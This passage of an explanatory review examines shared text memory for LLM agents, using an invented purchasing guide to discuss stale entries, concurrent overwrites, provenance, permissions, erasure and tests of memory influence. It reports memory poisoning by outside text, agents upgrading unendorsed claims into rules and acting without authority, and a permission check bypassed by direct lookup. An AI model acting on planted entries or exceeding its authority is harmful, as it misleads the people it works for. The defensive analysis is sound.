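Most searches for conflicts would miss the standing-desk entry, because it is compatible with the new threshold. A search could find it through a link to E1, but only if the employee or the agent had recorded the link when writing the entry. Software could instead automatically record everything the agent read before writing an entry, but *MemShift* (2026) cautions that such a list only approximates the real dependencies. If the agent read the whole guide before writing about desks, the software would also link the entry to E4, and every change of supplier would raise a false alarm.

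The two methods can work together. *TRACE* (2026) applies explicit replacements directly. For the rest, a model proposes many entries that a new observation might undermine, and a second step compares each with the original evidence. For example, a traveller's change of destination may undermine an old hotel recommendation, but a conversation about trains doesn't cancel an itinerary. Because both steps rely on a model's judgement, the paper offers no guarantee of finding every dependency. People would also have to maintain the links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends letting users correct and delete links as well as memories, since a wrong link can cause both missed and needless revisions.

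A company must also decide what the agent should do during the checks. If the company holds back the new E1 until someone has reviewed every dependent entry, the agent keeps using the old threshold. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which strict validation protects correct entries but can withhold useful updates. In the purchasing case, it would be better to change E1 at once and mark E3 as unsettled, so that the agent asks finance about a 6,000-euro order if one comes up before the review.

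Finding E3 doesn't determine how to change it, either. When a source file changes, a computer can rebuild everything that depends on it by running the same instructions again, but there are no such instructions for E3. A model might delete E3, change it to "A 6,000-euro order does not need finance approval", or raise the amount to 12,000 euros so that the guide still has an example of a large order. The 12,000-euro version would be true if policy B still holds. The "does not need" version would be true only if no other rule requires approval, which somebody in finance would have to confirm.

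## Several writers: authority, versions and tampering

Once someone has decided how to change E3, the new text goes into a guide that other people and agents may also be editing. Suppose the head of purchasing at the invented company corrects E4 to "Norda is the preferred supplier for hardware." A week later, the words "for hardware" are gone. One agent may have loaded the guide before the correction and saved its old copy afterwards. A background process may have found ten recent orders from Norda while consolidating the guide and written a broader entry. Or another agent may have seen someone buy paper from Norda, recorded that as a preference and worded it like a policy.

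If the company gave each agent a private store, every agent would have to learn everything separately. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. When an earlier session had recorded the decision in memory, the rate of repeated mistakes fell from 100% to zero. The agents had no other way to find the answer, so they would probably have followed a wrong entry too.

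### Two writers at once

Once an agent has read E4, that text stays in its context window. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that the agent goes on treating a value as current after somebody else has changed it. If the agent then saves its version, it overwrites the correction without an error message. In a test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once under a last-write-wins rule, and silent overwriting occurred in all 20 trials.

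Anthropic's memory for Claude Managed Agents, launched in April 2026, keeps entries as text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a check against overwriting. To change an entry, a program submits the change along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text it read. The service accepts the change only if the stored text still has that fingerprint. If the head of purchasing has corrected E4 in the meantime, the service refuses the change and the program has to read the entry again.

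The program has to request this check, and the documentation describes it only for edits through the API, while agents normally use ordinary file tools. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's launch announcement, says that several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other, but doesn't explain how. A valid fingerprint also doesn't show that an edit is correct. After a refusal, an agent may read the corrected E4, prefer its own version and save it with a valid fingerprint.

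Software teams often separate the writers instead. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, recommend giving each agent its own working copy of the files through git, a widely used version-control program. The agents can't disturb each other's files, and any conflict appears when somebody merges the copies. Git detects clashing edits to the same lines, but it doesn't check what the text means, so it would accept a new E1 and a new E3 that contradict each other.

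Git also works less well for office documents than for code. Pike (2026), in *The Brains of the Operation*, uses it for his own company's knowledge. He instructs agents to fetch changes often and upload every edit immediately, with separate entries in the history for human and agent edits. But colleagues can't edit the same document simultaneously during a meeting. Google Drive would synchronise files faster, though Pike notes that it doesn't resolve conflicts within a file or make the edit history easy to access.

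Even a tidy store can lose a correction if it rejects the new text as a near-duplicate. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a memory service from the company where several of them work, by submitting pairs of contradictory facts. In the 90 cases where the service accepted both facts, it always marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 submissions because a filter for near-duplicates ran before the program that looks for contradictions. Many of the rejected texts were exact duplicates, partly because the test material lacked variety, so the rejection rate for real corrections could be much lower. Still, the corrected E4 differs from the old one by only two words, so such a filter might block it.

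The rule that the newer fact wins fails when an agent restores the old E4, because that agent is always the most recent writer. *LatticeMind* (2026) therefore treats a dispute about credibility, such as one between an official policy and an old note, differently from a clash between plans. If two agents each plan to spend the last 4,000 euros of a budget, both plans may be sensible, so the system keeps both visible and plans again.

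### An inference that reads like a policy

The original E4 recorded that Norda was preferred but not that an agent had guessed this from one order. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. The store keeps a claim, which may be true, but loses the information that nobody entitled to decide had endorsed it.

To measure the problem, the study used 350 pairs of histories built from records of agents serving airline, retail and telecom customers. In each pair, the user stated a claim directly in one history, while in the other the claim came only from another source, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

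In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unendorsed claim was turned into an apparent fact, preference or rule. The other avoided this by keeping none of those claims. On average, the models dropped 74.0% of unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their status intact and upgraded 17.8%, so about two-thirds of the claims that survived had lost their caveat.

The researchers next gave agents a stored claim and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often the agents acted.

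| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the agents were given only the claim, they acted about as often when they shouldn't have as when they should have. The labels divided entries into three classes: authorised by the user, attested by a trusted source that can't decide for the user, and unendorsed. In a test of the whole process, with a model assigning the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agents still completed about 40% of the authorised tasks. That figure was low partly because the memories had already lost many of the claims the agents needed.

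Zhan and colleagues' policy treats anything a user states directly as authorised. In the invented company, the head of purchasing and the warehouse manager are both users, but only one chooses suppliers, so the labels would have to distinguish between employees as well as between people and tools.

The results in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) are less encouraging. Agents obeyed confident wording whatever its source and ignored passive source tags. The two findings may be compatible, because describing the source in words also helped only a little in Zhan and colleagues' tests, whereas their labels indicated what an entry could authorise. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends that agents keep a claim's original degree of certainty when they record it. For E4, that would mean writing "One order went to Norda; no preference confirmed."

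An expert who finds such an entry should make sure that the stored text changes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that agree with a user's claim and carry it into memory. For one agent, the failure rate on later tasks in the same field was 36.3% without a correction. It fell to 33.6% after two turns of retracting the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% after two turns of explicitly editing the memory. So even if an agent promises to remember that Norda is only for hardware, the expert should still check E4.

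### Recording where an entry came from

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and on what evidence. For the corrected E4, it might look like this:

- **E4.** Norda is the preferred supplier for hardware. *Decided by: head of purchasing, 4 May. Written by: ordering agent. Replaces: a preference inferred from one order.*

Each entry needs separate fields for the person who made the decision and the agent that wrote the entry. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a record, made at the time of each operation, of who performed it. Such a record could show which agent session changed E4, but not whether the agent was writing down an expert's decision or its own guess.

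Pike recommends recording when the text was drafted and reviewed, who reviewed it, and whether it is mostly AI speculation or a person's own thoughts. He also prefers attributed quotations to paraphrases. These details take up space in the context window and take effort to fill in. False details do extra harm, because a guess marked "decided by the head of purchasing" can look settled.

Software can reliably preserve the links once they exist. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four entries, each leading from an observation to a verified fix. They traced all 50 back to the start and found the right writer at every step, typically in about 1.2 seconds per chain. But their test program wrote the links itself, so the result doesn't show that working agents would record them.

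### Deciding who may overrule whom

Once entries record their provenance, the company can rank its sources. A consolidation process could then propose a change to E4 but not overrule the head of purchasing. The ranking has to depend on the subject, since finance decides the approval threshold and purchasing decides the suppliers. Ranking sources can also keep an outdated entry in place. If only finance may change E1, an agent that has seen three orders returned under the new threshold still has to wait for someone in finance to update the entry.

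Votes avoid the need for a fixed ranking. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe a store at the software company SAP where people and agents can vote on entries. The part of an entry's trust score that comes from votes is

*B* = (*vR* + *mC*) / (*v* + *m*)

Here *v* is the number of votes, *R* the share in favour, *C* the value the system assumes before any votes arrive and *m* the weight of that assumption. As in TEPA's formula, the assumption keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme score.

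Suppose *C* is 0.5, *m* is 10, and thirty employees' agents have each voted for the old E4 because it gave them a supplier quickly. *B* is then 35/40, or about 0.88. If the head of purchasing, who knows that the entry is wrong, votes against it and all votes count equally, *B* falls only to 35/41, or about 0.85. SAP's full score also accounts for examples, caveats and recency, but Dhanyamraju and Raghav have not checked it against success on later tasks.

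Permissions give firmer protection. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or writable. The file system rejects writes to a read-only store. The company could keep E1 and E4 in a read-only store and let agents record their observations elsewhere. Stores are writable by default, so someone has to set the restriction. A read-only store also stops the agent from correcting a policy it knows to be wrong. The agent can only add a conflicting note to its own store, and someone must then notice it.

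Limiting a memory's scope can keep one person's habit from being applied to everyone. *MemoSync* (2026) marks each entry as personal, project or session memory, so one employee's preference for Norda could remain personal.

Permissions work only if the software checks them on every route to an entry. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could read another group's entry by requesting it directly by identifier, although the agent's trust level should have prevented this. The software had identified the agent correctly but checked only which customer's account the entry belonged to. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed.

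### Drafts, approval and rollback

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a platform where colleagues share workspaces for making dashboards and reports. A workspace keeps the task instructions, a summary of the data's structure, the tool settings and the output rules, but discards the agent's reasoning and failed attempts. Owners control everything, stewards can edit the instructions and the finished work, and viewers can use both with their own data. Edits stay in a private draft until someone publishes them as a new version in git.

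The platform's evaluation tested what a workspace should remember. The researchers gave an agent a formatting rule, then asked for an updated dashboard without repeating the rule. The agent succeeded in 12 of 12 trials with a saved workspace, 8 of 12 with the full transcript of the earlier session, and none of 12 with no memory. The workspace and transcript results did not differ significantly, but the transcript used about twice as many input tokens. When users could restate their requirements, the agent completed 23 of 24 office tasks with the workspace, 17 with the transcript and 19 with no memory. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiments did not test simultaneous editing or the permissions.

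Díaz and colleagues want a second person to approve any rule that binds the whole team. In their example, a senior engineer makes the same correction three times. The team then turns it into a general rule and, after review, adds it to the file that every agent loads. An agent can draft the rule, but people decide whether to adopt it. Díaz and colleagues predict the benefits but report no test of them.

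Requiring approval delays good corrections as well as bad ones. It also adds to the work of reviewers, who may not read everything they approve. Díaz and colleagues cite an industry report on more than 10,000 developers in which AI adoption was associated with a 91% increase in time spent on code review.

In SAP's system, contributors approve each note before it leaves their machine, then several programs rewrite it, screen it and compare it with existing entries. By 22 July 2026, selected teams had contributed 900 notes, of which 483 produced 1,144 shared entries and 417 produced none. These figures don't measure whether the entries helped anyone. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that an incorrect entry that doesn't look suspicious can reach other agents and stay in use until enough people or agents vote against it.

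Version history helps when a bad edit gets through. Claude Managed Agents saves a copy at every change, so a developer can restore the expert's E4 by retrieving the earlier version and writing it back. Restoring E4 doesn't repair any entry an agent derived from the bad version. Restoring the whole guide to last week's state would also undo every good edit made since. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and recent versions of existing entries for longer, so a company that wants a complete history has to export it.

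Anthropic's dreaming process writes the consolidated memory to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so the head of purchasing can compare the two before any agent uses the new one. But if she corrects E4 in the original after the process has read it, the new store won't contain her correction.

### Separating what happened from what is true now

Pike divides his company's files into "point-in-time" documents, such as meeting notes and decisions, and a much smaller set of "evergreen" documents that his team continually reviews. "An employee ordered paper from Norda on 3 March" belongs in a point-in-time document. An agent should look for current policy, such as "Norda is preferred for hardware", in the evergreen documents.

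*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) observes that the agent still needs to know which statement replaced which. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) records this in a log that software only adds to, where a new decision can explicitly retire an old one. A fixed program, not a language model, builds the current summary from the log and can rebuild the summary if someone damages it. A six-month self-study of the system logged 3,228 events across 27 projects.

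The division requires somebody to keep reviewing every evergreen document. If nobody does, agents will trust a stale statement more because it sits among maintained ones.

### Entries planted from outside

Agents also read text from people outside the company, including suppliers with an interest in what the guide says. If an agent saves a claim from a supplier's website to the store, the claim can do harm long after the agent has closed the page. Later sessions receive it without the context that might have made a reader suspicious, and in a shared store it can mislead every agent. Agents may also base new entries on the claim, and those entries remain after someone deletes the original.

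Neither Zhan and colleagues' benchmark nor SAP's report measures how often outsiders plant entries in working systems. The benchmark's upgrade rate of 17.8% measures how often unendorsed claims gained authority under test conditions, and many of those claims were harmless suggestions or observations.

The authority labels stopped every unauthorised action in the benchmark's final test, but Zhan and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not alter the labels, the stored entries or the record of who said what. *Manufactured Confidence* considers an attacker who can write to the memory directly and use whatever confident wording is needed. It recommends that no important decision depend on a single entry. For example, an agent could check a change of supplier against the company's own supplier list, which would require one extra lookup.

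SAP's screening accepted no unsafe entry in 168 test runs, three for each of 56 invented cases. The system's developers wrote the cases and the standards for judging them, so the test may miss the same problems the screening misses. Dhanyamraju and Raghav don't claim that screening removes the risk, and they want people to inspect and test what agents do with shared advice. Read-only stores also help, because an agent that handles suppliers' emails doesn't need to edit E4.

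### Deleting an entry and its copies

Most of these safeguards keep old text, which becomes a problem when a company has to erase something. Suppose the guide contains the note "Ana has medical treatment on Fridays, so send urgent orders to her deputy", and Ana, an employee, asks the company to remove it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased without undue delay. The exceptions include records that the law requires an organisation to keep. The company might therefore have to keep Ana's signature on an order but not the note about her treatment.

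In Claude Managed Agents, deleting a note leaves its earlier versions in the store. Anthropic's documentation says that these "might be deleted after 30 days", so they may remain longer. A developer can redact an old version, which removes its text but keeps the record of who made the change and when. To redact the current version of a live note, the developer must first replace that version or delete the note.

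Other copies of the note may exist. Session transcripts remain until someone deletes them, and dreaming may have copied the note into a new store. In git, deleting the line changes only the latest version, and every full copy of the repository still holds the earlier ones. Exported histories and backups must be handled separately.

Summaries are harder to find. An agent may have condensed the note to "Send urgent Friday orders to the deputy." A search for Ana's name would miss this entry, but colleagues might still work out who it is about. Whether it counts as her personal data depends on whether someone could reasonably identify her from it. The company could trace the summary through its provenance if the agent recorded a link to the original note.

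But provenance is often personal data, since it shows which employee wrote what and when. Dhanyamraju and Raghav recommend replacing contributors' names with pseudonyms in routine records and strictly controlling access to the list that links pseudonyms to names. They also want companies to rule out using these records to assess employees' performance.

The company can make erasure easier by keeping personal details out of the shared guide. One arrangement Anthropic suggests is a separate store for each user, and permanently deleting a store removes all its entries and versions. The company would still have to delete the session transcripts and any copy of the note that an agent had written into the shared guide.

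## What reading the memory tells a person about the agent, and what it does not

After deleting the note about Ana, someone at the invented company opens the purchasing guide to check what the agent still knows. The guide is short and in plain English, so it is tempting to conclude that anyone who reads it understands the agent. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Everything the agent carries from one session to the next is in the store.
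2. An entry means the same to the model as it does to the reader.
3. The agent acts on the entries it retrieves.
4. People do read the entries.

Each of the four premises could fail for E1. The agent might also get the 5,000-euro figure from a second file, connect approval with something other than the size of an order, or retrieve E1 and ignore it. Or nobody may have opened the guide for months. Even if all four premises hold, they cover only what the agent has learned on the job, since no guide describes the habits a model acquires in training.

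### One state for the reader and the model

A person can safely assume that the memory they read is the memory the agent uses if the software guarantees it. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes an architecture with this guarantee. The model must use the same information that the user reads and edits, and nothing else from past interactions may affect its answers. ChatGPT doesn't offer this guarantee, since its memory can draw on details that its summary page may leave out.

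Park and colleagues call the requirement history sufficiency. In simplified notation:

if *S*(*H*) = *S*(*H*′), then Law *F*(*H*, *c*) = Law *F*(*H*′, *c*) for every *c*

Here *H* and *H*′ are two histories of use, and *S*(*H*) is the saved state that *H* leaves behind. *F* is what the system does when it next receives the input *c*, and "Law" means the probability of each possible behaviour. Suppose there are two copies of the purchasing agent, one that has ordered from Norda ten times and one that never has. If their guides are identical and they get the same request, they should be equally likely to pick Norda. If the first copy picks Norda more often, some record of its orders is stored outside the guide, perhaps in a cached conversation.

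An engineer can check this by saving the state, loading it into a fresh copy of the system and giving both copies the same input. Edits need three further checks. The answer that depends on the edited entry should change, unrelated answers should stay the same, and undoing the edit should restore the earlier behaviour. A system could pass all these checks and still be influenced by records outside it. If the purchasing site lists recently used suppliers first, the agent may keep choosing Norda regardless of what is written in the guide.

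Park and colleagues tested part of the idea on 44 cases from a public set of conversations, in which a user gives a value and later replaces it. They either left the old value out of the text supplied to the model for a single turn or retracted it in the store. On that turn, three small open models had the same accuracy either way, between 0.659 and 0.705. On the next turn, the omitted value came back in 31 of the 44 cases, and accuracy fell to between 0.432 and 0.523. When the value was retracted, it never came back, and accuracy didn't change.

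This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the first method never altered the store. Deleting a line from an ordinary text file would have worked as well as the retraction. The test is still a useful warning, since a user who looked only at the first answer couldn't have told a lasting correction from a temporary one. It also showed that a model may not use information it has been given. When the researchers asked what the value used to be, the models had been given the old entry in 31 cases but answered correctly in only 14 to 17.

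The working version of Transfiver is small, and its editing interface handles only fixed categories. Extending it to a store of free-form text, such as the purchasing guide, is still an open problem.

### A change that survives in another file

An agent may carry information between sessions in several files. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested what happens when someone restores only one of them. The agent had a memory and a separate file describing its character. Under the original description, the agent was supposed to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and under an edited version, concise and decisive ones. While the edited version was in place, the agent received repeated requests for speed and confidence and chose which of these interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

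GPT-4.1 mini gave advice on five difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

| Description | Memory | Score for the decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Same memory, left in place | 5.4 |

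The share of the change that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Someone who read only the restored description would have expected careful answers, but the agent gave fairly decisive ones. The memory was also text, so a person who read both files could have seen the stored preference for speed. The experiment therefore shows that reading only one file can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the agent had a hidden memory.

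It was also a small test with a single model family. A follow-up used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far the meaning of each answer moved from the original. With the original description restored, the answers were on average 78% as far away for GPT-4o mini, and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, as they had been with the edited description and the memory together. Tallam cautions that this doesn't establish that the memory carried the change. The memory in the follow-up was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks, and adding almost any text to a context window can alter an answer. A planned larger study will include filler text of the same length to separate the two explanations.

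Tallam also points out that the services behind these models keep nothing between calls. If someone restored the description and emptied the memory, the model would receive exactly its original input. For an agent built this way, the first premise is close to true if "the store" means all the text the software supplies. A reader of the purchasing guide would need to know whether the software also supplies a project file, old transcripts or a summary of them.

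### What an entry means to the model

A person and a model can learn different things from the same text. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which an agent's memory consistently paired the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. When a new problem included the word but explicitly required the total without doubling, the agent doubled it anyway and answered 122. A person checking that memory would probably have looked for errors in the sums, not for a connection between doubling and a day of the week. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such connections form.

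Something similar could happen with purchasing. If every large order in the agent's records came from the head office, the agent might associate the need for approval with the head office rather than with the size of the order, and let a large order from Lisbon through without approval. A person reading the records would find nothing to fix, because each one would be correct.

A label can also affect a model less than a person would expect. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an outdated memory still influenced an answer although the agent had recognised the newer one. A reader who sees "superseded" beside the old threshold would assume that the threshold no longer matters, but that is safe to assume only if the software also keeps it out of the context window.

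A shortcut saved in memory can lead an agent to stop checking. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory advised it not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. Asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022, the agent cited this advice and reported the total without opening the order. A language model labelled this run a failure. Without the memory, the agent opened a cancelled order and reported $365.42, which the model labelled a success. But another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so the answer can't have been about a cancellation in 2022, and the labelling model seems to have missed this. The agent's reasoning still shows how it used the advice, but the comparison doesn't show that the advice made its answer worse.

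### Changing the memory and watching the agent

A person can't tell from reading an entry alone whether the agent acts on it. Researchers test this by changing the memory while keeping the task the same. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness as how much an agent's behaviour depends causally on the experience it receives. They tested four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments, ranging from exam questions to online shopping. The stored experience was either raw, meaning step-by-step records of earlier attempts, or condensed into short lessons.

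The agents used the model Qwen3-235B and G-Memory, which holds both kinds of experience, to do household chores in the text game ALFWorld. The researchers removed each kind of experience, scrambled it, or replaced it with unrelated or meaningless text. The table converts some of their percentages into counts.

| Change to the memory | Tasks completed, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Emptied the agents' own raw records | 96 |
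| Replaced a curated set of raw records with records of unrelated tasks | 64 |
| Replaced the lessons with meaningless symbols | 104 |

The agents depended heavily on the records and hardly at all on the lessons. The same was true of GPT-5.2, whose success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in the agents' own records. Changes to the lessons had small and inconsistent effects.

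This may be because the raw records crowded out the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but replacing them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore didn't come from the lessons' content, although a person reading them would naturally have assumed it did.

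These replacements were mild. The unrelated advice included statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion," which an agent can't act on while shopping. The paper's example of corrupted advice garbles a few words but leaves most of the sentence legible. Neither version shows what an agent does with advice that is clear, relevant and wrong.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested this in *The Compliance Trap*. They wrote 231 browser tasks, each with a correct path and a tempting wrong one, and gave agents short notes on what to do and what to avoid. Some notes were helpful, some were plausible but wrong, and some came from a different task on the same site. The agents saw the note at every step. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

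| Model | Success without a note | Helpful note | Wrong note | Note from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

The notes from other tasks had little effect, so added text alone can't explain the other results. With the wrong note, the first three models all fell to about 1.3%, or three tasks out of 231, so the stronger models, which started higher, dropped further. Because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks so that following the wrong note would lead to failure, the figures don't predict how much harm a wrong entry does in an ordinary store.

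Placing the note below each web page instead of in the agent's instructions changed the damage by no more than half a point on the three open-weight models. Adding a warning to verify before acting reduced the damage to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the benefit from helpful notes by 11.0 points. The warning apparently made the agent rely less on both true and false notes.

A third experiment changed notes that the agents had written themselves. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours without an assigned task. Each agent kept one text file of events and another of knowledge and techniques. The researchers then set goals, such as getting as many objects as possible onto a high rock called the Spire. Agents with these files averaged 10.3 objects in an hour, compared with 3.5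 for identical agents with blank files.

Cloos and colleagues tested single pieces of knowledge by erasing every mention of one technique from both files and running each version five times per goal. One agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. Without that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals didn't change. Another agent had learned that blocks fly higher if thrown in mid-jump. Erasing this raised the time it needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The same edit improved its score for carrying objects up the Spire, possibly because the agent went back to placing them by hand. That last result is less certain because the study compared three edited agents on four goals each, and with five runs per version some differences could arise by chance.

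The most likely reason these notes mattered so much more than the lessons in the first study is that they were more specific. The island notes described tricks the model couldn't have known, and the notes on browser tasks named real buttons. Many of the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study were general advice that a capable model might follow anyway. If specificity is the reason, a person reading the purchasing guide can be more confident that the agent uses the figure in E1 than that it uses an entry such as "Check the details before ordering."

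### A test on E1

The company can run this kind of experiment on its own guide. Suppose it sets up a copy of the purchasing site that sends no real orders, then gives the agent 40 requests for purchases costing between 5,500 and 7,500 euros. All the results here are invented.

E3 records that a 6,000-euro order needs approval, so it could guide the agent even without E1. The company therefore first replaces E3 with the general policy "Large orders need finance approval" in every version of the guide. It also starts each run from the same saved copy of the guide, so that nothing the agent writes in one run can affect the next.

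| Version of E1 | What the agent reads | Orders sent to finance, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Orders above 5,000 euros count as large. | 36 |
| Reworded | An order is large if it costs more than 5,000 euros. | 35 |
| Altered | Orders above 8,000 euros count as large. | 8 |
| Removed | Nothing about size | 22 |

Two differences matter:

intact − altered = 36/40 − 8/40 = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

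intact − removed = 36/40 − 22/40 = 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35

The first difference shows how much the agent's choice depends on the figure. The second compares the agent's choices with the entry to its choices without it. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 55 to 85 percentage points for the first difference and 17 to 53 for the second. Rewording the entry changed only one order, so the wording alone can't explain the effect.

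Finally, the company should restore the original E1 and repeat some of the orders. If the agent no longer sends about nine in ten to finance, something other than E1 changed during the test. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for robots. Replacing a robot's stored history with one from a task with the opposite target sent the robot towards the wrong target. Restoring a damaged history then tests whether the correct behaviour returns. A changed action alone would be weaker evidence, because any disturbance to a memory might cause one.

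The test so far measures the agent's choices, which are the same whatever the company's real policy is. Whether they are successful depends on that policy. If the threshold is still 5,000 euros, all 40 orders should go to finance, and E1 raises the success rate from 55% to 90%. If the threshold is now 10,000 euros, none should go, and E1 lowers the success rate from 45% to 10%. An agent that depends strongly on its memory is easier to predict from the guide, but it is also more likely to follow an outdated entry.

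### When changing the entry changes nothing

Suppose instead that the agent sends about the same number of orders to finance with every version of E1. The company should rule out several other explanations before concluding that the agent ignores the entry.

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent never received E1 | Look at the text the software supplied |
| The figure appears somewhere else | Search the other files and the site, and remove every copy |
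| The model would make the same choice anyway | Run the task without E1, and try a threshold the model wouldn't guess |
| The orders didn't depend on the change | Use amounts between the old and altered thresholds |
| The agent had better evidence | Look at the pages it saw before deciding |
| The agent's behaviour changed but its success didn't | Compare its choices and steps as well as the results |
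| There were too few runs | Add more, and report a confidence interval |

Zhao and colleagues altered the memory of an agent running Qwen3-32B in seven ways and tested it on questions that require facts from several articles. The agent scored 62 out of 100 with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 with the altered versions. They suggest that the model's own knowledge was often enough to answer such questions. If so, the test shows little about what the agent does when it needs its memory.

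An agent can also be right to ignore an entry. *MemHarness* (2026) describes an agent whose memory included an instruction to click "Buy Now" after choosing the required options. The agent followed the instruction when the price was within the user's $50 limit. When the researchers raised the price above that, it rejected the instruction and went back to searching. A purchasing agent should likewise disregard E1 if the order page shows a newer threshold.

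Success rates can hide reliance on memory, too. On a set of 75 web tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 4 E4B began by following a wrong note in 63% of cases. A language model judged whether the first action matched the note, and Gemma might have taken some of the matching actions without the note. Its success on those tasks fell by only 2.1 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, because it would have failed most of them anyway. A company that looked only at completed tasks could therefore conclude that the notes had no influence.

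A small test can also miss a real effect. If the agent sent 20 of 40 orders to finance with E1 and 20 of 40 without it, the difference would be zero, but the 95% interval would run from about −22 to +22 percentage points. The entry might still be changing the decision on one order in five.

### Who opens the memory?

The fourth premise concerns people, and there is little direct evidence on how often they inspect or correct an assistant's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly requested 4.64% of them, or about 327. ChatGPT made the rest automatically. The paper doesn't show how many users later looked at the entries, but people have less reason to check a statement if they don't know the system has saved it.

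*Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own support chatbots, found that some wanted to remove certain memories. One participant wanted to keep everything, and another suggested a way to block a memory and reactivate it later. These answers show that people want control over the memory, but not whether they would use it.

Being able to read a memory doesn't guarantee that people will read it either, as the lapsed runbook reviews at Amazon Web Services and the skipped entries in the SemanticCommit study showed. The problem gets worse as the memory grows. At ten seconds a note, reading the 7,500-note wiki mentioned earlier would take almost 21 hours.

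The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, which requires only that somebody can find the right entry after something goes wrong, without reading the whole store. When finance returns a 6,000-euro order with a note that it didn't need approval, an employee has a reason to open E1. But if the agent keeps paying Norda slightly more than necessary, nobody may notice, and E4 can stay unread for years.

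### Reading text compared with reading weights

If the company had trained the 5,000-euro threshold into the model, there would be no E1 to open. Researchers would need interpretability tools, which trace how a model's weights, the numbers inside it, contribute to its output. These tools can estimate where a fact has its effect, but they don't produce a list of what the model knows. Tallam gives weights an observability score of 0.15 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for memory and 1 for a description the agent keeps of itself, though these scores are illustrative, not measured. Memory scores only 0.55 because a person can read what it contains without knowing how strongly it will affect a decision.

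Reading a text memory doesn't show how much it influences the agent's output. Zhao and colleagues used a simplified form of integrated gradients to estimate the influence of each part of an agent's input. The condensed lessons had little influence throughout the model, the raw records had a moderate influence, and the text of the current task dominated the later stages of processing. These results agree with their experiments, but the method measures only the strength of the influence and can't show how the model interpreted a lesson.

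Text has its clearest advantage over weights in editing. Edits to the weights can damage the model, as described at the start, and that would also spoil the test on E1. If an agent behaved differently after someone edited the threshold out of its weights, the cause could be the missing threshold or other damage from the edit. With a text file, the company can produce all four versions of E1 in a few minutes and know exactly how they differ.

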